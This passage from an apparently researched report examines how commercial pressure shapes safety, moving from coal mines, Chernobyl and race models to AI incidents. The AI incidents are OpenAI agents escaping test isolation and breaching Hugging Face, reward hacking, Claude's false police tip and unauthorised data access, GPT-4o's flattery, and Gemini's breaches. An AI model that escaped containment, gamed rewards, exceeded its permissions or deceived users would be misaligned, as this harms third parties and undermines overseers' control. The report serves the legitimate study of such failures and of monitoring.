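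Coal prices were falling in these years. Gilje and Wittry explain that shareholders who know little about a mine cannot tell whether poor results come from low prices or bad management. Managers who fear for their jobs then have a reason to raise output by taking risks that probably won't cause an accident. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever publicly listed, and mines were not randomly assigned to owners, but the result fits evidence from buyouts that safety improved after companies left the stock market.

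### Which kinds of pressure matter

Every owner in these studies wanted profit, so the desire for profit alone can't explain why safety improved in some industries and got worse in others. Safety depends more on whether an accident would soon cost the owner money, and on whether outsiders could see the danger and punish the company for it. Debt, a shortage of cash and targets barely within reach seem to increase risk, whereas steady profits seem to reduce it.

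Most of this research counts ordinary injuries, and BP's experience at Texas City showed that injury counts can badly mislead a company about its risk of explosions. The coal study suggests that these counts may understate the risk of rare accidents, because the new owners kept the obvious dangers under control but let the unlikely ones grow.

### Chernobyl had no shareholders

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, killing about 30 workers within a few months and spreading radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet state owned the plant, designed the reactor and employed the inspectors, and nobody stood to profit.

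The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. Engineers had planned the test for the previous afternoon, but a grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which pushed it into the night shift. The reactor's power then fell far below the planned level. The operators could raise it only part of the way, and they went ahead with the test while the reactor was unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first increased the reaction instead of stopping it.

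Soviet designers had known about this flaw since 1983, when tests at a reactor in Lithuania revealed it. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (1992) found in *The Chernobyl Accident* that the designers had told other plants to expect changes but had not made most of them, apparently because people widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. NASA's managers treated the O-rings in much the same way. The advisory group blamed the Chernobyl accident on a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, as well as the reactor's design and the operators' actions.

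At Chernobyl, electricity quotas and an overdue test created production pressure without a market. A frontier developer that became a charity or a government laboratory could therefore still face pressure that leads to an accident, particularly if the same body set its deadlines and inspected its work. Chernobyl doesn't show that profit is harmless, because pressure can have more than one source.

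### Why a company that fears catastrophe may still spend too little

Even when managers neither overlook nor underestimate a risk, a company can spend less on safety than society would want, because it cannot lose more than it has, however much harm an accident causes.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion, and an accident would do $10 trillion of damage. A $20 billion precaution would reduce the chance of the accident by one percentage point. For society, the precaution is worth 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so the developer should pay for it. But the accident can cost the owners at most $1 trillion, so the precaution is worth only $10 billion to them, and they would save money by refusing it.

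In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that could cost them $100,000 in damages as though it could cost only $30,000. In general, let *x* be spending on safety, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *L* the damage it would do and *A* the company's assets. The best level of safety minimises society's total cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A company that is liable for all the harm it causes, but can pay only up to *A*, will instead try to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. If *A* is smaller than *L*, it will spend too little on safety.

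A company that would bear only part of the damage from an accident may still spend a great deal on safety. Suppose an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage starts with a 10% chance of happening, and every additional $10 billion of safety spending halves that chance. A company with $1 trillion to lose would spend about $28 billion, reducing the risk to roughly 1.4%. It could truthfully tell the public that it had removed most of the danger. But the best choice for society would be to spend about $61 billion and reduce the risk to roughly 0.14%, a tenth of the level the company chose.

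Shavell also shows that companies may start projects they shouldn't. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because most of that damage would fall on other people.

The problem is less severe if the law makes a company pay only when it has been negligent. Suppose the accident in the first example has a 3% chance of happening without the $20 billion precaution and a 2% chance with it. If the company has to pay for any accident, the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $10 billion, from $30 billion to $20 billion. If it has to pay only when it has skipped the precaution, taking the precaution removes the whole $30 billion expected loss, so the company will take it. This works only if a court can tell afterwards which precautions were reasonable, which is difficult in a new industry. It also assumes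 that a careful company would survive the accident, but a catastrophe could destroy its business whatever a court decided.

Nuclear power companies seem to have behaved as this theory predicts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* quotes the author Kenneth Bergeron on smaller reactor containment buildings, which are meant to hold in radiation if the core melts. Owners paid for expensive measures to make a meltdown less likely, which also protected their plants. They were less willing to strengthen the containment buildings, because stronger buildings would help the public only after a meltdown had already ruined the plant.

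The argument considers only money, but executives have other reasons to prevent a global catastrophe. They and their families would be among the victims, and some run AI companies partly because they fear one. But even an executive who would personally sacrifice anything to avoid a disaster still has to persuade investors to accept the spending, and the investors' financial losses could not exceed what they had invested.

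### The race to be first

Competition can make even that executive cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
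- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

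The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But it also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. The two effects balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*.

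Teams behave differently when they know more. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the team in second place, again with 1 as the maximum. It can be only as careful as its lead allows. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

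| Number of teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **3** | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| **5** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and greater enmity both make a disaster more likely. With three teams that know nothing about capabilities, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the risk from 33% to zero. The danger is also greater when μ is small, because teams then differ little in skill and can win mainly by taking risks. Information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to drop a precaution. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls this effect surprising, since people usually expect openness to make a race safer.

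Nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which every precaution slows a team down and no customer, court or regulator can punish a careless team. *AI race* notes that the model could describe any technology where the first team to develop it gets most of the benefit and teams can go faster by relaxing their precautions. Commercial AI fits only partly, because several companies have sold similar AI systems at the same time, and a company that causes a small accident may lose customers long before anyone wins the race.

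Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies can change the conditions that make racing attractive. They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every developer might prefer that all were careful, but none wants to be careful alone. A developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts others to do the same and expects to share the benefits. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little when a rival breaks its word, if the rival gains little by doing so, and if everyone would suffer from a reckless race. They suggest joint safety research, more openness to outside oversight, and rewards for meeting high standards.

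In the race model, sharing benefits lowers *e*. The two papers largely discuss different kinds of information, so their conclusions about openness conflict less than they seem to. A race can speed up when a developer learns that a rival is nearly as capable, but knowing that the rival really is taking precautions can make it safer for the developer to take them too.

### What AI developers earn, owe and spend on safety

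The leading AI companies face several of the financial pressures that the statistical studies linked to accidents. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. The company had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is around 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments could put pressure on managers much as loans would, because Anthropic will need much more revenue to pay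 for them.

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market. The basic offering was about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The coal study gives a reason to worry about the listing. Most shareholders can see whether a developer's revenue has met expectations but can't judge whether its tests are thorough, so managers might accept risks that seem unlikely to cause harm before the next results.

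The listing could also make the company safer. It brought in a lot of cash, and Cohn and Wardlaw linked injuries to a shortage of cash. Analysts may ask about safety as well as sales. In Shavell's model, a company takes more care as its assets grow, so shareholders with $1.75 trillion at stake have more reason to prevent a disaster than the owners of a small start-up. This incentive would shrink if the share price collapsed, which is also when the pressure to cut costs would be greatest. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study to show which effect is stronger.

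Outsiders know little about what AI developers spend on safety. In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the responsible team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to that share. OpenAI broke up the team the same month.

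Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, because companies in other industries don't usually keep track of safety spending either. Cohn and Wardlaw found no systematic figures and had to rely on examples, such as an oil and gas drilling company that estimated it had spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, or 7% of its total income. An AI developer would also have to decide what to count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also easier to sell. A company that included all such work could report a very large safety budget while spending little on preventing a catastrophe. A budget may also leave out the cost of delays, and holding back a release for a month of tests might cost much more than paying the testers.

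### The case that safety pays

Many people in business would say that this argument underestimates how much accidents hurt a company. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate. Injuries interrupt production, lower morale and force employers to offer higher wages for dangerous work. Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to punish an unsafe airline. Private equity firms usually make the most money from a company by selling it on the stock market, and they were more likely to do so if its injury rate had fallen further.

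The argument applies well to much of what AI developers sell. A bank will not let an AI agent that sometimes invents account numbers handle payments, and a software company will stop using one that deletes its files. Developers that want these customers have to make their models more reliable and better at following instructions. A serious accident could also lead governments to restrict the whole industry, so even a company that cared only about profit should want to avoid causing one.

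Revenue also pays for safety research. Studying the most capable models requires access to them and a lot of computing power, which few charities or universities can afford. If a cautious developer stopped selling its models, it might lose the money and staff it needs to study them, while less cautious rivals took its customers. Airlines had fewer accidents after profitable years, and companies with more cash had fewer injuries, which gives some support to the idea that a struggling AI developer would be more dangerous than a prosperous one.

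But good management may explain both lower injury rates and higher profits, and Cohn and Wardlaw could not rule out such explanations. By contrast, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those providing a safe workplace were generally less likely to survive. Safety+Health's *Researchers study link between worker safety, business longevity* reports that organisations with injury claims lasted up to 56% longer than those without any. This comparison is difficult to get right because an organisation that lasts longer also has more time for someone to get hurt. High claim costs did threaten some companies, especially young or small ones.

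Even if safety is profitable on average, customers reward only the kinds of safety that they can see and that affect them. Someone who pays for a coding agent will soon notice if it writes bad software. But they cannot tell whether the developer's next model is securely contained during testing, and they may lose nothing if that model escapes and attacks another company.

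## What did OpenAI miss before its models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen models get around the same kind of restrictions, and two clearer warnings followed before the break-in. The tests stopped only once in that time, for about three days.

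Most of the public evidence about those weeks comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, which describes the company's own mistakes. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the outside researchers OpenAI brought in examined only 7 to 13 July, so they did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings. The company has little reason to invent evidence against itself, but it may have left some out.

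### The damage

The models ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Along the way, they took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its own customers' data.

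Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But he asked OpenAI to publish the details and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports.

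### Late May: a team sees the problem

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models. Many of the agents in these training runs were supposed to work alone and without internet access. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not identify the team or explain what it did next. The team may have lacked the power to stop a training run, or may not have thought it necessary. Early messages on the board were fairly innocent, such as a request for a missing file, but someone at OpenAI knew that the agents had already broken two of the environment's basic rules.

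### 27 June: the test continues

A month later, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. They also discovered that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

These people knew what the agents were doing and could have called for a halt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why they didn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. A plausible guess is that they were misled by the test itself. ExploitGym involves models attacking software, so an alarm about an attack could look like a sign that the test was working.

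This could be a case of the normalisation of deviance only if the staff on call in June knew that agents had used a message board in May and that no disaster had followed. If they didn't know, the problem was closer to structural secrecy, because each group saw a single odd event and the pattern was visible only when those events were put together.

### 4 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded an internal service and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the flaw that had let them in. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker, and on 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed.

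This was the best opportunity to prevent the break-in. The tests had already stopped, so OpenAI would have lost only time by waiting until it understood what its models had been doing. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant, although other staff had found it eight days earlier. They rebuilt a damaged service, which was a sensible response to the problem they thought they had. This also happened to erase the message board.

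The repair lasted about a day. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

### 11 to 21 July: Hugging Face finds out first

The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown attacker had broken in. The next day, with its tests still running, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

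At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, and in the five and a half hours or so between, the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

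Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI had already built monitors that read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

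That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the incident and knows what to look for. However, the agents were not subtle. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, but its reason for doing so does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor can read a model's reasoning without stopping the model from attempting the task.

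### The employees' emails

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, syndicated in The Straits Times, 2026).

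The newspaper saw the employees' emails, so they almost certainly gave the warning. Reporters may also have seen the executives' answer, or they may have only heard about it from the employees, whom the newspaper did not name. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards in response comes only from those two employees. They are also the only source for a broader complaint in a longer Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). They said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company ignored them or acted too slowly.

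OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every report of a security problem seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said OpenAI was improving its practices as models became more capable, but recognised that it needed to move faster. He also said it had slowed some development to strengthen safety in research and testing. In 凤凰网's account of his reply, he did not address whether executives put a release date ahead of monitoring.

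The article does not say which release the executives were worried about. OpenAI did spend time on at least one kind of danger, holding weeks of talks with government officials about possible misuse before widely releasing its latest models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Officials worried about misuse by customers could cause problems for a launch. No outsider was asking how OpenAI monitored its tests, so employees had to argue for monitoring by themselves.

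### Training had rewarded cheating

OpenAI also found that it had partly taught its models to behave this way. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to complete tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it exactly and earned the reward.

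Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time from there. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved in the break-in. The company says some faulty tasks are hard to avoid at the scale of its training.

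The tests then gave the models a strong incentive to cheat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Its creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI nevertheless let agents work on them for far longer than its commercial products allow, because it wanted to measure the most the agents could do. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

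As with GPT-2's reversed reward, the models learned to do what their developers had rewarded instead of what the developers wanted. GPT-2's output was obviously wrong, but a model that cheats well produces a correct answer, so a company that checks only the answers won't notice the cheating. OpenAI had records of the models' reasoning that showed how they got their answers, but it did not search those records thoroughly for cheating until after the break-in.

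### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts go to staff who are on duty around the clock. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

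The new 30-minute rule requires a test to stop unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. On 27 June, the test carried on because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden when they had to prove that Challenger was not ready to fly. The rule should help most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in June, although staff under pressure could still learn to dismiss alarms as false too easily.

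The other reforms concern how people respond to warnings. OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart, which suggests that this was unclear in June and July. The company says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. OpenAI at first treated even the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as misalignment, meaning that its models had pursued their goals in ways it never intended.

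OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. Some of its automatic graders now assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and give credit to a model that recognises that a task is broken and stops.

### Deadlines, immaturity or a hard problem?

Three explanations could account for OpenAI's failure. Commercial deadlines may have led it to neglect safeguards. It may have been a young company that had grown faster than its procedures. Or the problem may have been so new and difficult that a patient organisation would have missed it too. The evidence for each varies along the chain of events:

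| What went wrong | Commercial deadlines | Immature organisation | Hard technical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests ran without chain-of-thought monitoring** | Supported by the emails and two anonymous employees | Likely, because OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring its coding agents | Unlikely, because the monitors already existed |
| **The May sighting did not lead to action** | No direct evidence | Likely, because reporting rules were unclear | Partly, because the behaviour was new |
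| **The test continued after 27 June** | No direct evidence | Likely, for the same reason | Partly, because a hacking test resembles an attack |
| **Tests restarted on 7 July** | Possible, given how quickly they resumed | Likely, because leaders did not know what other staff had found | Partly, because the agents went on to use a flaw nobody knew about |
| **OpenAI missed the intrusion for a week** | Only if deadlines explain the missing monitoring | Likely | Unlikely, because Hugging Face detected it |

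The best argument against blaming deadlines is that no launch depended on finishing those tests in July. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first public statement that the main model in the break-in was a research prototype it never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a product, also took part, and competition can hurry research as well as launches. In the same statement, OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which implies that research had been faster under the old ones.

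Other staff have described a similar attitude. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five unnamed people who said that employees had complained to top leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

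OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. The five people also worried that spies or rivals could steal the company's technology, which is a different danger. Their account is evidence about OpenAI's general priorities, but it doesn't show why anyone made a particular decision in June or July.

Immaturity fits more of the chain, and people outside the company also saw signs of it. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. The company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, mocked the effort they had gone to, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit security group, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. He said his report made no progress until he contacted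 Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to an unnamed source cited by AsiaOne, which suggests that much work remained.

This explanation is hard to separate from the commercial one. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a lab that had grown astonishingly fast in four years and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its infrastructure. A company chooses how quickly to grow. If it takes on more dangerous work to stay ahead of rivals before it has the procedures to manage that work, commercial pressure is partly responsible for its immaturity.

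The third explanation is right that nobody knew about several of the software flaws the agents used, and that a slower company might not have found them either. But Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that isolated environments have been failing for more than 30 years. Security engineers therefore now assume that attackers will eventually escape, and they add further defences to limit the damage. By that standard, OpenAI's mistake was to depend so heavily on one barrier while testing models that were good at breaking barriers.

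Events after the break-in give the third explanation more support. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new protections and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. By then the company had strong reasons to be careful and had already accepted costly delays, which suggests that containing such models is difficult even for developers who are trying hard. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during tests, which could mean either that containment is hard or that the whole industry was moving too fast.

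But difficulty can't explain why OpenAI failed to act on what its staff had seen in May and June. A patient organisation might still have suffered the first escape, but it would have been much less likely to restart the tests on 7 July without finding out what the agents had been doing.

The strongest case that commercial pressure contributed to the break-in therefore depends on the emails. If executives turned down better monitoring to meet a release date, OpenAI may have lacked the safeguard most likely to have prevented the break-in because of a deadline. This argument is weaker because the emails were sent months before the July tests, and OpenAI could have had other reasons for leaving those tests unmonitored.

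The executives' written replies, the notes from staff on call on 27 June, and the record of who approved the restart would help settle the matter. Some of these may become public. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident, and attorneys general from other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

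## Do other AI failures have the same organisational causes?

OpenAI was the main source on its own failure at Hugging Face, but an independent body with legal powers investigated an earlier accident involving Uber. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, which later examined Boeing's lost door plug, published its findings in November 2019.

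### Uber's test car

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of her past movement. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people who cross the road away from a marked crossing. The software registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently.

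That left only the human operator to stop the car, and she was looking at her phone. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with this braking switched on, and the car missed Herzberg in 17 of them.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In late 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight. Uber had moved its cars there in December 2016 after refusing to apply for a testing permit in California.

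The unit earned no revenue, but it had deadlines. The New York Times reported shortly after the crash that Uber wanted to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that staff in Arizona were preparing to impress the chief executive on a visit in April. Uber said that the second employee had mostly labelled data and was not there for safety. Some employees disagreed at the time. The Information reported that five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives to warn that test cars were being damaged almost every other day, and recommended putting two people back in each car.

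Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on, removed the one-second delay and monitored operators in real time. Most of these safeguards cost little, and Uber had previously used two of them and given them up. Deadlines probably contributed to the death, though the NTSB did not say so. It is harder to blame deadlines for Uber's neglect of the camera recordings, because watching a sample would not have slowed the tests.

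### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. The model praised bad ideas, fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post-mortem published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

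Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have backed up their impression with a number. It relied on the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Thiokol's engineers had lost a similar argument when they could not quantify their worry about cold O-rings.

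Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a developer giving more weight to a measure of popularity than to a warning. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had compared several versions, and that users were more likely to return daily to the one it chose. A company that sells subscriptions has an obvious interest in daily use. But OpenAI may have sincerely taken users' approval as a sign of quality, as many software companies do. Its post-mortem does not mention revenue or a deadline.

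OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user figures were good, and to test for flattery. It could correct the mistake quickly because it had kept the model's weights and the fault was visible in ordinary conversations.

### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and said that an update to the code around the model had accidentally restored old instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The update had been live for 16 hours.

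Companies usually guard against such mistakes through change control, which requires someone other than the author to check a change before it takes effect. xAI had already had trouble with this in May, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that had bypassed the company's review, and promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later, a faulty update still took effect and stayed live long after users had noticed the results. In its apology, xAI did not explain who had reviewed the update.

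xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new instructions. On 9 July, the day after the outburst, it launched its next model, Grok 4, without publishing a report on its safety tests. Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question, and xAI changed its instructions again.

The timing suggests that xAI was in a hurry, but no internal documents have confirmed that the launch affected how it checked the update. xAI also had a possible motive for taking risks besides money. Musk had long wanted a less "politically correct" chatbot, and on 6 July xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Wanting a provocative chatbot makes it harder for a company to notice when its answers have gone too far.

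### Claude on real websites

Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI and describes itself as focused on safety, so its failures are a useful comparison. On 9 October 2026, it disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the usual fee.

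On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. It had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out when it came across a page about the murder. In the tip, it claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched a description, but the page contained no description. The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

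Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the instructions did not rule out sending forms. Kroll and colleagues list limited imagination about what could go wrong as one reason organisations underestimate risk, which fits both this case and Uber's failure to plan for people crossing in the wrong place.

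The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days, until 28 September, to find the tip and about nine more to tell the police. Like Uber, which had not reviewed its camera recordings, Anthropic had the evidence but had not looked at it.

There is no public evidence that a deadline or a sales target caused any of this. Convenience may have contributed, since testing on live websites is easier than building realistic copies. But the simplest explanation is an incomplete list of rules and poor monitoring.

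Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also moved some tests offline and began transferring its internal agents to centrally managed systems. These measures took time, and Anthropic adopted them for incidents it considered minor. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already paused some training after earlier, more serious break-ins, but that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development altogether.

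### Google, Meta and a shared contractor

Those earlier break-ins involved an outside contractor, Irregular, a security firm that runs hacking tests for several AI developers. In a typical test, a model has to retrieve a piece of data from an invented company's network. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during one of these tests. The invented company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular said that the model should not have had internet access but did. These details come from Wall Street Journal reporting, summarised in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

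Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that Gemini had guessed credentials for websites it thought were part of the test, and had stopped in all three cases. The Journal reported instead that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found working credentials in a public code repository in the other two. If Gemini did stop when it recognised a real company, that is an important difference from OpenAI's agents, which carried on attacking Hugging Face. But Gemini had already broken in by then, so stopping only limited the damage.

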